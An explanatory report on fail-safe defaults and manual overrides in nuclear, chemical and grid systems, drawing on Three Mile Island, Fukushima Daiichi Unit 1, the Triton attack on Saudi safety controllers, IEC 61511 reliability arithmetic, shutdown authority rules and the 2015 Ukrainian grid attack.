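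The Commission approved the revised policy in May 2023 but made it more flexible. The NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* allows applicants to propose alternatives to independent manual controls if the plant's design is comparably safe.

### Reactors designed to need no operator action

Some newer reactor designs aim to survive accidents without operator help, for example by using natural physical processes for cooling. US regulations now have a category for them, the "self-reliant-mitigation facility". *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires such a plant to meet its safety criteria without relying on human action. Its safety features must not need manual operation when equipment fails, and no credible human error, whether a wrong action or a missed one, may disable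 them.

This is stricter than the 1979 rule, which told operators not to turn off the injection pumps. A plant would not qualify for the new category if a credible mistake of that kind could disable cooling it needed. However, analysts have to decide beforehand which errors are credible, and they could miss a combination of events like the one at Three Mile Island, which the crew said they had never encountered at the plant or in a simulator.

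The case for independent manual controls is weaker in these designs. If cooling starts without a command from software, a software fault cannot stop it from starting. But the NRC applies its policy on digital systems regardless of a plant's licensing route, so a self-reliant plant with a digital safety system must either provide the controls or justify an alternative. Dorman foresaw that some designs might not have a main control room, and said staff would consult the Commission if the policy did not fit.

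People will still operate these plants. The eCFR provides for licensed operators who handle the controls, but it requires emergency operating procedures only if the plant has developed them for human actions in an accident. It also allows a reactor to adjust its output to outside demand if an automatic protection system, an automated controller or a human operator can immediately block an unsafe request. Any one of the three is enough, so a machine may be the only safeguard that blocks an unsafe outside command.

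### The right to start and the right to cancel

Nuclear regulators treat the power to start a protective action as separate from the power to cancel one. Operators should be able to start protection whenever they think it necessary, using controls that a software fault cannot block. They may cancel it only when measurements show that the plant no longer needs it, or when the protection has become a danger.

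A button labelled "stop" can start protection, as when it stops the chain reaction, or cancel it, as when it stops the injection pumps. In a chemical plant, shutting down by hand normally starts protection, provided that staff do it in a safe order.

The difference in treatment makes sense because an unnecessary shutdown usually loses only some production, while cancelling a necessary injection can wreck a core. The NRC's bulletin of 21 April restricted overrides and also told plants to train operators to shut the reactor down promptly by hand after certain faults, including a loss of feedwater.

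Letting people start protective systems also guards against mistakes in the automation. Some reactors made by Westinghouse, another manufacturer, injected emergency water automatically only if pressure and pressurizer level were both low. In an accident like the one at Three Mile Island, the level could stay high, so injection might never start. The designers had relied on the same assumption that misled the crew. The NRC's *Review of Operational Errors and System Misalignments* describes an order to let low pressure alone trigger injection and to instruct operators to start injection by hand.

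However, starting protection also has drawbacks. A review of incidents up to 1980 found a high rate of unneeded injections, particularly at Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox plants. According to the NRC, operators at Babcock & Wilcox plants had routinely started injection pumps by hand after a reactor shutdown to restore the pressurizer level. After the accident, they were told not to do this after every shutdown.

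The hardest cases are those where the automatic action is wrong. ONR bars operators from negating a "correct" safety action, but somebody has to judge whether it is correct. A software fault can trigger protection when there is no hazard, and equipment can have more than one safe state. At Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1 in 2011, automatic logic closed valves on the isolation condenser, a cooling system that the reactor needed. Operators must be able to reverse such an action. The NRC's 1979 conditions suggest that this is less risky if operators base the decision on several measurements rather than one gauge, and restart the protection if the safety margin disappears.

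## Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1: a safe default that shut off the cooling

To reverse a wrong automatic action, operators need to know it has happened and have a working control. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the electrical equipment at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast. As the power failed, safety logic closed valves on the Unit 1 reactor's emergency cooler. The designers of that logic had chosen closed valves as the safe state for a broken pipe, but the pipe was almost certainly intact. For more than two and a half hours, the crew didn't know the valves had closed and had no working control to reopen them.

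### A cooler that runs without pumps

The cooler was an isolation condenser, and Unit 1 had two of them, A and B. Each was a large tank of water with tubes running through it. The tanks were outside the containment, the sealed vessel around the reactor. Steam from the top of the reactor flows through the tubes and condenses as it heats the water in the tank, and the condensed water flows back down to the reactor by gravity. When the water in the tank boils, its steam escapes through vents in the building's wall.

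When the isolation condenser is on standby, its steam line is open and its return line is closed, according to the American Nuclear Society. High reactor pressure opens the return valve, and circulation begins. The tank holds enough water for about eight hours before someone has to refill it. The plant's blackout procedure allowed about six hours.

Each condenser had four motor-driven valves. The steam line and the return line each had one just inside the containment wall and one outside it. Operators started and stopped the condenser with the outer return valve and left the other three open. The outer valves ran on direct current (DC), which batteries can supply. The inner valves ran on alternating current (AC) from the mains or the diesel generators, because AC motors better withstand the heat and pressure inside the containment.

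These pipes carried steam from the reactor out through the containment wall. If one broke outside the wall, radioactive steam would pour into the building and the reactor would lose its water. The valves therefore had to close quickly without waiting for an operator.

The Japanese government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations explains the mechanism in *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS* (TEPCO is Tokyo Electric Power Company, the plant's owner). If the pipe broke, sensors at a bend in it would detect steam rushing towards the break. This would interrupt a small current that normally flowed through the detection circuit, triggering a command to close all four valves. Loss of battery power also interrupted the current and triggered the same command.

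Engineers often build protection this way because otherwise a cut wire could disable it without anyone noticing. At Unit 1, the close command also took priority over the automatic start, so even if the reactor's pressure rose, the condenser would stay off until an operator pressed a reset button.

### The afternoon of 11 March

The earthquake struck at 14:46. The control rods went in automatically, and the diesel generators started when the outside power failed. Before the generators took over, the reactor's protection system briefly lost power and shut the main steam lines. This was another fail-safe closure, and it did no harm because the condensers were available. Pressure rose in the closed reactor, and at 14:52 both condensers started automatically.

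The condensers cooled the reactor so fast that its pressure dropped by more than a third. The plant's rules limited cooling to 55°C an hour, and at 15:03 the crew closed both return valves to stay within that limit, according to the Investigation Committee. But operators told a separate commission, appointed by Japan's parliament, that they had stopped the condensers to check for a leak. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority could not settle the point, and its *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014) reports that the parliamentary library refused to release the testimony.

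From 15:17 the crew used only condenser A. They opened its return valve three times, for about two minutes each, and closed it for the last time at 15:34.

The tsunami flooded the site about two minutes later. Unit 1 lost AC power at about 15:37, and seawater in a basement also disabled the DC supply. The lights went out and the alarms stopped. By 15:50 the crew could not read the reactor's water level or any other important measurement.

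The valves' movements in those minutes depended on the order in which the power supplies failed. Motor-driven valves are fail-as-is, so none would have moved if all the supplies had failed at once. The Nuclear Regulation Authority thinks the water first reached the basement panel that powered the detection circuit. The circuit that sent the close command was on the floor above and stayed dry. The outer valves' motors probably also kept their power a little longer, and they needed it for at most 15 seconds. Investigators later found condenser B's outer supply valve fully closed, though nobody had closed it.

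### The unknown position of the inner valves

Investigators are less sure about the inner valves. A plant recorder stored data every minute until 15:36:59. By then, the AC supply to condenser B's inner valves had failed, while the outer supply valves were still open. B's inner valves therefore probably lost motor power before the close command arrived, and stayed open. TEPCO reached the same conclusion in 2013.

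Condenser A matters more, because it was the one the crew later tried to restart. The AC supply to its inner valves was still working at 15:36:59. The valves stayed open if AC then failed before DC, but if DC failed first, they started to close and would have stopped partway if AC failed before they finished, which took about 20 seconds. The Nuclear Regulation Authority could not determine which happened, and high radiation and the valves' location made them difficult to inspect.

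The best indirect evidence is the water in A's tank. In October 2011 the tank was 65 percent full, against a normal level of about 80 percent. Modern Power Systems reported that TEPCO concluded the inner valves had not shut completely, since some steam must have come through to boil off the missing water. But hours of proper cooling would have boiled off far more water. The Investigation Committee inferred that the valves were open only slightly, and the Science Council of Japan (2017) estimated that the isolation valves were almost completely closed.

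The parliamentary commission disagreed, arguing that DC power could not have failed before AC, because AC recharges the batteries. It thought hydrogen from the overheated fuel had filled the condenser's narrow tubes and stopped the flow. The Nuclear Regulation Authority rejected the first argument, since a charger is no help once its power panel is under water, but it could not rule out that hydrogen had blocked the flow.

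How much of the accident to blame on the safety logic depends on whether the inner valves were open. The crew had turned condenser A off three minutes before the blackout, so it would have been off even if the logic had moved no valves. They would then have had to reopen one valve to restart it. Because of the logic, they also had to reopen the outer supply valve and perhaps two inner valves, which they could not operate. If the inner valves were open and hydrogen blocked the tubes, the main problem was that the crew did not open the outer valves until 18:18. One simulation cited by the Nuclear Regulation Authority has core damage beginning at about 18:00.

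### Why staff thought the condenser was running

At Three Mile Island, the crew had taken an unlit lamp to mean that a valve was shut. At Unit 1, the power failure had put out all the valve lamps, so the crew could not tell which valves were open. They also could not remember whether they had left the return valve open or closed, and nobody thought of the automatic closure.

No one on the shift had operated the condenser before that day. Senior colleagues had told some of them that it roared and blew steam from two vents, nicknamed the "swine's snout", when running, but for more than two hours nobody thought to look for the steam. The emergency manuals relied on working instruments and did not cover a loss of both AC and DC power.

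The plant's emergency centre, in another building, was following six reactors mostly by telephone because its data display had lost power. Site superintendent Masao Yoshida expected the condenser to be working, although the staff had the basic knowledge to question this. When the Investigation Committee later asked TEPCO personnel whether containment isolation valves would close or stay open in a power failure, all said they thought the valves would close.

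Several signs pointed to a loss of cooling:

- **16:42 to 16:56.** A water-level gauge came back briefly and showed the level falling by 60 centimetres in 14 minutes. At 17:15, engineers in the emergency centre calculated that the top of the fuel would be exposed within an hour.
- **17:50.** Workers on their way to check the condenser's tank found radiation beyond the range of their meter at the doors of the reactor building, and turned back.
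- **18:18.** Some lamps on the control panel lit up again. They showed both of condenser A's outer valves closed, including the supply valve, which operators normally left open.
- **Shortly after 20:00.** A measurement put the reactor's pressure at roughly the level that opens its safety valves.

The crew understood the lamps, suspected that the automatic closure had worked, and opened both outer valves. Then they went to an outside door to look for steam, but the vents were on the far side of the building. They saw a little steam above the roof, and soon none. They feared that the tank was nearly empty, though it was well over half full, and that uncooled steam might burst the pipes, so they closed the return valve again at 18:25.

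The shift supervisor had the authority to decide this, but the emergency centre did not learn of the decision. The supervisor reported by telephone that there was little steam and perhaps too little water in the tank. The person who took the call took this to mean that the condenser was running and needed a refill, which the crew could manage alone. At 21:19 a gauge showed the reactor water level 20 centimetres above the fuel, a reading the committee thinks was wrong. When the crew reopened the valve at 21:30 and reported it, nobody at the centre asked how long it had been closed.

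This misunderstanding delayed the use of other cooling methods. By 17:30 the crew had a diesel fire pump ready, but it was too weak to push water into the reactor while the reactor was at full pressure. Lowering the pressure meant opening relief valves, which required about 120 volts from batteries that the crew did not have. Staff at the emergency centre did not collect batteries for the valves that evening because they believed the condenser was working.

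The committee's *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011) concludes that the mistake delayed water injection and the release of pressure from the containment. An explosion wrecked the reactor building at 15:36 the next day. The committee thought it too early to judge whether faster action would have prevented the explosion. It concluded that closing the valve at 18:25 made almost no difference, because the condenser was hardly working by then.

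### One default and two hazards

General Design Criterion 23, in an appendix to the US reactor licensing rules in the eCFR, applies when a plant's protection system loses power, becomes disconnected or meets conditions such as fire, steam or water. The system must then fail into a safe state, or into one that the designer has shown to be acceptable on some other defined basis. The criterion did not bind a Japanese plant, but applying it to Unit 1 shows how much the judgment that a state is safe depends on which hazard the designer has in mind.

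The table compares three possible defaults for the valves. During a station blackout, when a plant loses all AC power, the condenser can run as long as the batteries last. The default therefore matters when the batteries fail too, as they did at Unit 1.

| Valves on loss of power | Pipe broken outside the containment | Blackout with the pipe intact |
|---|---|---|
| Close | The leak stops; the reactor needs other cooling | Cooling stops until someone reopens the valves |
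| Open | Steam and water keep escaping from the reactor | The condenser cools for six to eight hours, or longer if staff refill the tank |
| Stay put | The leak continues if the valves were open | Cooling continues only if it was already on |

Closing the valves is best for the broken pipe and worst for the blackout, and the reverse is true of opening them. Leaving them in position makes the outcome depend on chance. At Unit 1, the condenser would have been running if the tsunami had arrived four minutes earlier, during one of the two-minute openings.

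The designers' choice is defensible. A broken pipe starts releasing steam at once, while the simulation suggests that a blackout left more than two hours before core damage, so it is reasonable to automate the response to a break and leave the blackout to people. Closing the valves also does little harm when only one detection circuit has failed, because the second condenser and other cooling systems remain available.

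The argument is much weaker when the whole plant loses power, because the blackout is certain and a broken pipe is only a possibility, even after an earthquake. The committee found no sign that this earthquake had broken the condenser's pipes. Condenser B was not a dependable spare, because losing power to one condenser's control circuit would have closed the valves on both.

Under Criterion 23, closing would count as a safe state for a broken pipe. For a blackout, the designer would have to rely on the second option and show that the reactor could manage without the condenser. This would have been hard at Unit 1, because the high-pressure injection pump needed battery power to start and the fire pump could not help until battery power had opened the relief valves. A common-cause failure of the DC supply disabled the condenser and its substitutes together. An analyst would have found this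 only by considering the simultaneous loss of AC and DC power, which the plant's manuals did not cover.

### Ways to keep the cooling, or to recover it

Narabayashi, in *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter*, argues that the accident would soon have ended if the isolation condenser had kept operating. The condenser was passive in that it needed no pump, but its valves depended on electricity. A fully passive cooler also needs valves that end up in the right position without power. One solution is to put the whole cooler inside the containment, so that a broken pipe leaks into a vessel built to hold the steam. The valves can then open by default. But the heat also stays inside the containment and has to be removed another way.

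**Valves that people can turn by hand.** The inner valves had handwheels, but nobody could reach them inside the containment. Moving the valves outside would make them reachable, but then nothing could stop a leak if the pipe broke between the containment wall and the first valve. Handwheels are more practical on the outer valves. Workers turned back at 17:50 because of radiation, but the crew operated other valves by hand in the reactor building after 18:30. Opening the outer valves by hand would have restored cooling only if condenser A's inner valves were open.

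**Independent batteries.** Unit 3's DC panel stayed dry, so its crew could still read the water level, and they started a cooling system from the control room at 16:03. They then switched off less important equipment to make the batteries last. Early on 13 March they stopped a cooling pump that they thought was no longer supplying enough water. The committee found that the crew had underestimated the risk of the batteries running down. They failed to lower the reactor's pressure, and no water from another source entered the reactor until 9:25.

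Extra batteries can also make a wrong closure more likely. The valves at Unit 1 closed because their motors had power for longer than the detection circuit. A backup supply for the motors alone would have ensured that the valves closed fully. The detection circuit's supply has to last at least as long as the motors' supply, or the logic has to distinguish a dead circuit from a broken pipe.

**Readings that survive a power cut.** Some instruments at Unit 1 needed no electricity. *The Damage and Accident Responses at the Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, part of the committee's final report, describes needle gauges in the reactor building that showed the reactor's pressure. In each one, water pressure flexed a curved tube, which moved the needle. The outer valves also had position gauges, which investigators could still read more than two years later. But all these gauges were in a building that was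 becoming dangerous to enter. A few essential readings, such as water level and valve position, should be available somewhere people can safely stay, on a power supply that a basement flood cannot reach.

Staff also need a rule for when there is no reading. They should act as though a reactor's cooling is off until somebody confirms that it is on. At 16:45 nobody could confirm that emergency cooling was working, so Yoshida took the safer course and told the authorities that it had failed. Ten minutes later he withdrew the report because the water gauge had come back, even though it showed the level falling.

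## The Triton attack: when the emergency shutdown system is itself compromised

At Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1, the safety logic worked as designed, but closed valves were the wrong default for that emergency. In 2017, intruders got into the safety computers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to change the logic. Investigators found the intruders' software, later named Triton, only because the plant shut down unexpectedly. The choice of target was alarming because switching everything off often does not make a chemical plant safe, so staff rely on these computers to shut it down properly.

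### Four layers of protection

Take a vessel in which two chemicals react and give off heat. A typical plant has four ways to keep it from bursting:

1. An ordinary controller adjusts the flow of cooling water to hold the temperature steady.
2. If the temperature rises anyway, an alarm sounds and an operator reduces the flow of chemicals into the vessel.
3. At a higher limit, the safety instrumented system, with its own sensor and computer, shuts the feed valve whatever the operator has done.
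4. If the pressure still climbs, it pushes open a spring-loaded relief valve, which lets gas out to a flare that burns it. The relief valve needs no electricity or software.

The second layer works only if someone interprets the alarm correctly. In November 2014, high-pressure alarms sounded at DuPont's La Porte plant in Texas. According to Perez, staff attributed them to water collecting in the vent pipes, a familiar problem. The real cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

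The main standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, IEC 61511-1 (2016) from the International Electrotechnical Commission, limits how far designers may rely on the first layer, the plant's ordinary controls. They may not assume that these controls will cause a dangerous failure less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. They may assume that an ordinary control system reduces a risk tenfold at most, unless they build and manage it to the safety standard. A backup controller running in parallel does not count as an independent layer, because it shares parts and built-in software with the main one. An AI system that did the ordinary controller's job would presumably face the same limits, however well it had performed.

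### Shutting down in the right order

Cutting all power to the vessel stops the feed pump, but it also stops the cooling pump and the stirrer while the chemicals already inside go on reacting, so the temperature can rise out of control. A safer sequence is to stop the feed, keep cooling and stirring until the reaction dies down, release any remaining pressure, and only then close the vessel off. A robot arm can make a controlled stop in a second or two, but a large plant may need hours.

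IEC requires designers to define the safe state for each safety function and to identify safe states that would be dangerous in combination. For example, each of five vessels may be safest when it vents to the flare, but all five venting at once could overload the flare. Each function must also act within the process safety time, which is the time the hazard takes to cause harm.

Even so, a power cut usually triggers the plant's automatic shutdown. Typically, an electric current holds each safety valve in its running position. If the current stops, a spring moves the valve to its safe position, so the feed valve closes and the cooling-water valve opens. A broken wire has the same effect as a shutdown command, as it did in the detection circuit at Fukushima. The parts of the shutdown sequence that need power, such as the cooling pump, must have a backup supply.

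Perez notes that this arrangement is common practice and not a requirement of the standard. Some safety devices need power to act, which makes sense where a false trip would be dangerous. For these, the IEC requires the plant to detect a loss of power, air or hydraulic pressure, raise an alarm and respond to the fault. One method is to keep a current too weak to operate the device flowing through the circuit, so that a break is detected at once.

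### How likely a safety device is to fail when needed

A shutdown valve may stand open for years before anyone needs it to close. If it seizes in the meantime, nothing on the control panel changes. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure. They look for such failures with proof tests, in which they operate the device and repair it if it doesn't work.

Suppose a device fails in this way 0.000002 times an hour on average, or about once in 57 years. Just after a test, the chance that it is broken is close to zero. Just before the next test, the chance is roughly the failure rate multiplied by the time between tests. An emergency could come at any point between the two, so the average chance is about half the final figure:

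average probability of failure on demand ≈ (dangerous undetected failure rate × test interval) / 2

A year has 8,760 hours, so with yearly testing the device's average probability of failing in an emergency is 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.009. That is roughly one emergency in 114. With a test every five years, the probability is about 0.044, or one in 23. These figures assume that each test finds every fault and that repairs take very little time.

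If the vessel has two feed valves in a row, either of which can stop the flow, and they fail independently, multiplying 0.009 by itself puts the chance that both are broken at about 0.00008. This is slightly too low if staff test both valves on the same day, because both are then most likely to be broken at the same time, late in the year. The correct average is (failure rate × test interval)² / 3, or about 0.0001. Testing one valve in January and the other in July would reduce it to about 0.00006.

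Real valves often share a manufacturer, a maintenance crew and the same dirty fluid. Suppose 10 percent of failures have a cause that disables both valves at once. For those failures, the pair is no better than a single valve, so they contribute a tenth of 0.009, or about 0.0009. The remaining failures add a little under 0.0001. The total is about 0.001, roughly ten times the figure for independent valves.

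| Arrangement | Tested every year | Tested every five years |
|---|---|---|
| One valve | 0.009 | 0.044 |
| Two valves, fully independent | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| Two valves, 10% of failures shared | 0.001 | 0.006 |

A third identical valve would hardly improve the last row, because a cause that disabled two would probably disable all three. Buying a different kind of valve or removing the shared cause would help more. Even different kinds of equipment can share a cause of failure. IEC gives the example of residue from the process, which can plug both a relief valve and the sensors of the safety instrumented system, defeating the third and fourth layers together.

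The IEC grades safety functions by these probabilities. A function at safety integrity level 1 fails on between one in 10 and one in 100 demands, and each higher level is ten times stricter, up to level 4. By probability alone, the single valve would reach level 2 if tested yearly but only level 1 if tested every five years. A real function also includes a sensor and a computer, whose chances of failure add to the valve's. If a hazard seems to need its risk cut by a factor of more than 10,000, designers must first reconsider the process, for instance by keeping less of the dangerous material on site.

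The standard's first edition, IEC 61511-1 (2003), kept AI out of some of these systems. To use certain programmable safety computers at level 2 based on their past record, a company had to show that they did not use artificial intelligence or reconfigure themselves while running. The edition long predates today's models, but the restriction still makes sense for software that keeps learning, because past performance and a yearly test are poor evidence about a controller that may behave differently a month later.

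### A manual override that nobody tests

The same arithmetic applies to a stop button. At the failure rate above, a button and its wiring that are never tested would have about a 16 percent chance of a hidden fault after ten years, and 30 percent after twenty. With a yearly test, the chance would never exceed 2 percent.

The test also has to run end to end, which IEC describes as from the fluid at the sensor to the fluid at the valve. For a stop button, this means pressing it and checking that the flow has stopped, because the valve could be stuck even if a lamp comes on. A full test may interrupt production, which gives managers a reason to postpone it. The 2003 edition therefore requires equipment for testing during operation if a plant's scheduled shutdowns are further apart than its proof tests.

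A button cannot stop the flow if the valve it operates has seized. Suppose the button and the automatic system operate the same valve, and that valve accounts for half of the automatic system's 0.009 probability of failure. The flow would still fail to stop in about four or five of every thousand emergencies, even if the button worked perfectly and somebody pressed it immediately.

### The shutdowns at the Saudi plant

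According to E&E News' *The inside story of the world's most dangerous malware* (2019), two emergency shutdown systems tripped at 7:43 p.m. on 4 August 2017 at Petro Rabigh, a complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, and part of the complex went offline. Engineers in the control room had seen nothing unusual, either on their screens or in the plant.

The cause was in the safety computers, a Schneider Electric product called Triconex. Julian Gutmanis, an Australian security consultant who went to the plant that summer, found that hackers had installed software that let them take over the safety instrumented systems, as Giles (2019) reported in MIT Technology Review. The hackers had gained remote access to a computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers.

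In December 2017, the security company FireEye reported that controllers had "entered a failed safe state", which shut down the process. Perez concludes that the attackers caused the shutdown by accident. Purdue cyberTAP's *The Triton Malware Attack* instead reports that another safety system detected the changed code. Either way, the plant stopped because of a fault in the safety system, and neither account mentions dangerous conditions in the process.

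According to Perez, press reports also describe an earlier shutdown in June 2017. If the same intruders caused it, the plant restarted while they still had access to its systems. Staff may easily dismiss an unexplained trip as a nuisance, especially if it is holding up production. Triton gives them a reason to check, before restarting, that the safety computers still contain the right program.

The US government blames TsNIIKhM, a Russian state research institute, for the Triton attack. The Treasury sanctioned the institute in 2020. In March 2022, prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, who worked there, and unnamed others. The indictment accuses them of trying to cause physical damage and of intentionally damaging systems that controlled safety equipment, according to Urgent Communications' *Indictment of Russian national offers glimpse into methodical targeting of energy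 firm*. They also allegedly tried to break into a US oil-refining company, apparently with similar aims, according to Packet Storm's *Feds Allege Destructive Russian Hackers Targeted US Oil Refineries*. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) warned that the institute was still targeting the energy sector. These government findings and accusations are not court verdicts.

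The fail-safe default helped the plant here. The controllers responded to an internal fault by stopping the process, so the attackers' mistake caused a shutdown that people could not ignore. If the controllers had kept the plant running, it might have operated with unreliable protection and no visible sign of trouble. But this defence depended on the attackers making a mistake. If they had altered the logic without causing a fault, the valves could have stayed open when the vessel overheated.

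### Why an attack defeats the arithmetic

Probability calculations for safety systems mostly concern random hardware faults. If a vessel overheats once in ten years and its safety system fails on 0.9% of demands, the two should coincide about once in 1,100 years. That figure holds only if the overheating and the failure are independent.

An intruder with access to both the ordinary controls and the safety computers could disable the protection first and then make the vessel overheat. Adding more safety computers of the same model would help little, since the intruder could load the same altered program into all of them. Such an attack is a deliberate common-cause failure, and failure rates from past equipment faults cannot predict it.

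A safety system therefore needs to be isolated from attackers as well as from accidental faults. The Saudi plant's supposedly separate safety system had its own controllers, but intruders could remotely reach a computer used to program them. According to Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, the indictment showed how attackers can use access to a company's office network to get into the networks that run its equipment.

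Operators need to know when a protective function has acted or a colleague has bypassed it for maintenance. Connecting the safety and control networks lets them see this on the screens they already use. The IEC allows the two systems to exchange operating information if this does not compromise safety. Sending readings out of the safety system is much less risky than letting someone send new programs into it.

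The 2003 edition already drew this distinction. It required operators' displays to prevent changes to the safety software, and noted that staff might have to disconnect programming equipment during normal operation. An engineer then has to go to the controller to change the safety logic, which could delay a repair. That delay is usually acceptable because safety logic should seldom need to change. Ordinary controls need frequent adjustment, so isolating them this way would be much harder.

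The 2016 edition also requires companies to assess how somebody could attack the safety system at any stage from design to maintenance, and to design it to withstand the risks they identify. The *SIS Engineering Handbook* (2018), from the engineering consultancy Kenexis, lists intrusion detection among a plant's safeguards, alongside alarms and pressure relief. A spring-operated relief valve has an advantage over intrusion detection and alarms because it has no software for an intruder to change.

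### A stop button that bypasses the safety computer

Clause 11.2.8 of the 2016 edition covers a safety computer that fails or runs the wrong program. It requires a manual control, such as an emergency stop button, that is independent of the "logic solver", the computer that triggers the shutdown. The control must operate the "final elements", the valves or switches that carry out the shutdown. In the vessel example, the button could cut the current holding the feed valve open. The spring would then close the valve even if the computer was still signalling it to stay open.

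This is close to the NRC's rule that a manual control should connect after the safety computer. However, the IEC clause allows an exception if the plant's safety requirements specification, which sets out what each safety function must do, directs otherwise. One reason for an exception might be that a button that closed every valve at once could be dangerous in a plant that relies on the computer to close them in order. Designers could instead provide several buttons, each for a part of the plant that people can safely stop separately.

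The 2003 edition adds that when staff need to bypass part of the safety system for maintenance, the bypass should leave the alarms and manual shutdown working. Otherwise they would lose both the automatic protection and its substitute.

An independent button would have let the Saudi operators stop the process even if the attackers had successfully rewritten the logic. But the operators would not have known when to press it, because their screens looked normal. As at Three Mile Island, operators also need at least one measurement they can trust, such as a pressure gauge whose reading does not pass through the same computers.

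### Who may order a refinery to stop

Someone also needs the authority to press the emergency shutdown button. US federal rules, enforced by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), leave emergency shutdown to qualified operators. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld other employees' right to refuse dangerous work, but refusing to work does not remove the hazard.

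California went further after a pipe failed at Chevron's Richmond refinery in August 2012. The fire endangered 19 workers, and about 15,000 residents sought medical attention for smoke-related symptoms (Wilson, 2020, *California's Revised Safety Regulations for Oil Refineries*). The state's refinery rule, which took effect in 2017, also gives contractors' employees the right to refuse work and to recommend a shutdown (California Department of Industrial Relations). These workers might otherwise have little standing with the refinery's managers. Refineries must document every recommendation to shut down and every shutdown that an operator orders for safety reasons.

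In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a similar provision for the chemical plants and refineries covered by the strictest tier of its accident-prevention rules.

| Decision | Federal workplace rules | California refinery rule | EPA's 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a dangerous task | Employees facing death or serious injury | All employees, including contractors' | No specific provision |
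| Recommend a shutdown | No specific right | All employees, including contractors' | Employees who know the process |
| Order a shutdown | Qualified operators | Qualified operator in charge of the unit | Qualified operator in charge of the unit |
| Grounds for a shutdown | Conditions in the plant's emergency procedures | A process safety hazard | Potential for a catastrophic release |

The EPA provision may never take effect. Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux Again* (2026), a law firm's note, lists a delayed compliance date of May 2027 for it, but in February 2026 the EPA proposed to rescind it. The agency argued that employee participation mainly concerns worker protection, which is OSHA's responsibility, and that the two agencies' rules should match to avoid confusion. The Office of Management and Budget lists the plan as still at the proposal stage and estimates that the whole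 package would save roughly $235 million to $242 million a year.

Companies can comply more easily when EPA and OSHA rules match, but OSHA's rules don't give workers the right to recommend a shutdown. Rescinding the EPA's version would remove that protection at plants other than California's refineries, unless a state or the company provided it. A release can also harm people outside the plant, as the Richmond fire did, so the public has an interest in these rules as well as workers.

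California is revising its rule too, in response to a lawsuit by the Western States Petroleum Association, an industry group. SAFTENG's *CAL OSHA's proposed PROCESS SAFETY MANAGEMENT FOR PETROLEUM REFINERIES* describes changes to the definitions of employee representative and highly hazardous material. The state held a hearing in January 2026, but the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* showed no effective date as of July.

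Where staff must stop a plant in sequence, it makes sense to let everyone recommend a shutdown but only the operator order one. A contractor may be the first to see a leak but not know which valve to close. But the operator can reject the recommendation, perhaps under pressure to keep producing. A written record makes a rejection harder to hide afterwards, but it does not stop the plant at the time. California relies on more than people. Its rule ranks removing the hazard as the most effective safeguard and procedures as the least effective, below active devices such as automatic shutdowns.

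Government officials usually have to act more slowly, so their powers are useful against a plant that is dangerous for weeks but not against a vessel that may burst in minutes. OSHA's inspectors have no power to shut a plant themselves, even when workers are in imminent danger. Instead, the Secretary of Labor has to seek an order from a federal court, which must let the people needed for a safe and orderly shutdown stay. When going to court is impractical, the EPA can issue its own order, lasting up to 60 days. In the European Union, national authorities must prohibit a major-hazard site from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient.

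Triton raises the question of what the operator in charge can do when the temperature and pressure look normal but someone may have altered the safety computers. IEC requires a plant that finds a dangerous fault in its safety system to compensate for the lost protection or, if it cannot do so safely, to bring the process to a safe state. California's phrase "process safety hazard" is probably broad enough to let the operator order a shutdown for suspected tampering. Elsewhere, the operator might have to find a matching condition in the plant's emergency procedures, and procedures that list only temperatures, pressures and leaks would not include one.

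## Ukraine 2015 and Poland 2025: grid operators cut off from their controls

Unlike operators at the Saudi plant, who saw nothing wrong on their screens, grid operators in Ukraine could see intruders switching off their substations on 23 December 2015 but could not stop them. On 29 December 2025, attackers in Poland cut grid companies off from at least 30 wind and solar farms, though the farms kept generating power.

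Most grid equipment is fail-as-is, meaning it stays in its last state when control is lost, so the default was much the same in both countries. As a result, customers in Ukraine who had already lost power stayed without it, while electricity kept flowing in Poland.

### An hour in the Ukrainian control rooms

The attackers targeted three regional companies that deliver electricity to homes and businesses. Dispatchers at each company used a supervisory control system, known as SCADA, to monitor many substations and to open and close circuit breakers, the heavy switches that connect and disconnect power lines. The attackers had been in the companies' networks for months and had stolen staff passwords. The remote connection to the control network required only a user name and password, so anyone who had them could do what a dispatcher could.

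*Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage* (Whitehead, Owens and colleagues, 2016) reports that breakers began to open at one company at 3:30 p.m., at another a minute later and at the third around 4:00. Dispatchers watched and filmed the cursors moving across their screens. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that the intruders had changed passwords, so dispatchers who lost their workstations could not log back in. At 4:10, staff at one company disabled an administrator account, but the intruders continued with another account. One company cut off remote access in time to save a single substation.

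About 225,000 customers lost power, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert based on interviews with the companies' staff. The US government later blamed Russian state hackers. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) says the attackers opened breakers at more than 50 substations. An earlier count, in E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), was at least 27, which its authors thought was too low. (E-ISAC is the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information, and SANS is a training institute.)

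At first the dispatchers could see the breakers opening, but their own commands no longer worked. Then they lost their view of the grid as well, when the attackers wiped computers and, at six o'clock, cut the backup power to one control centre.

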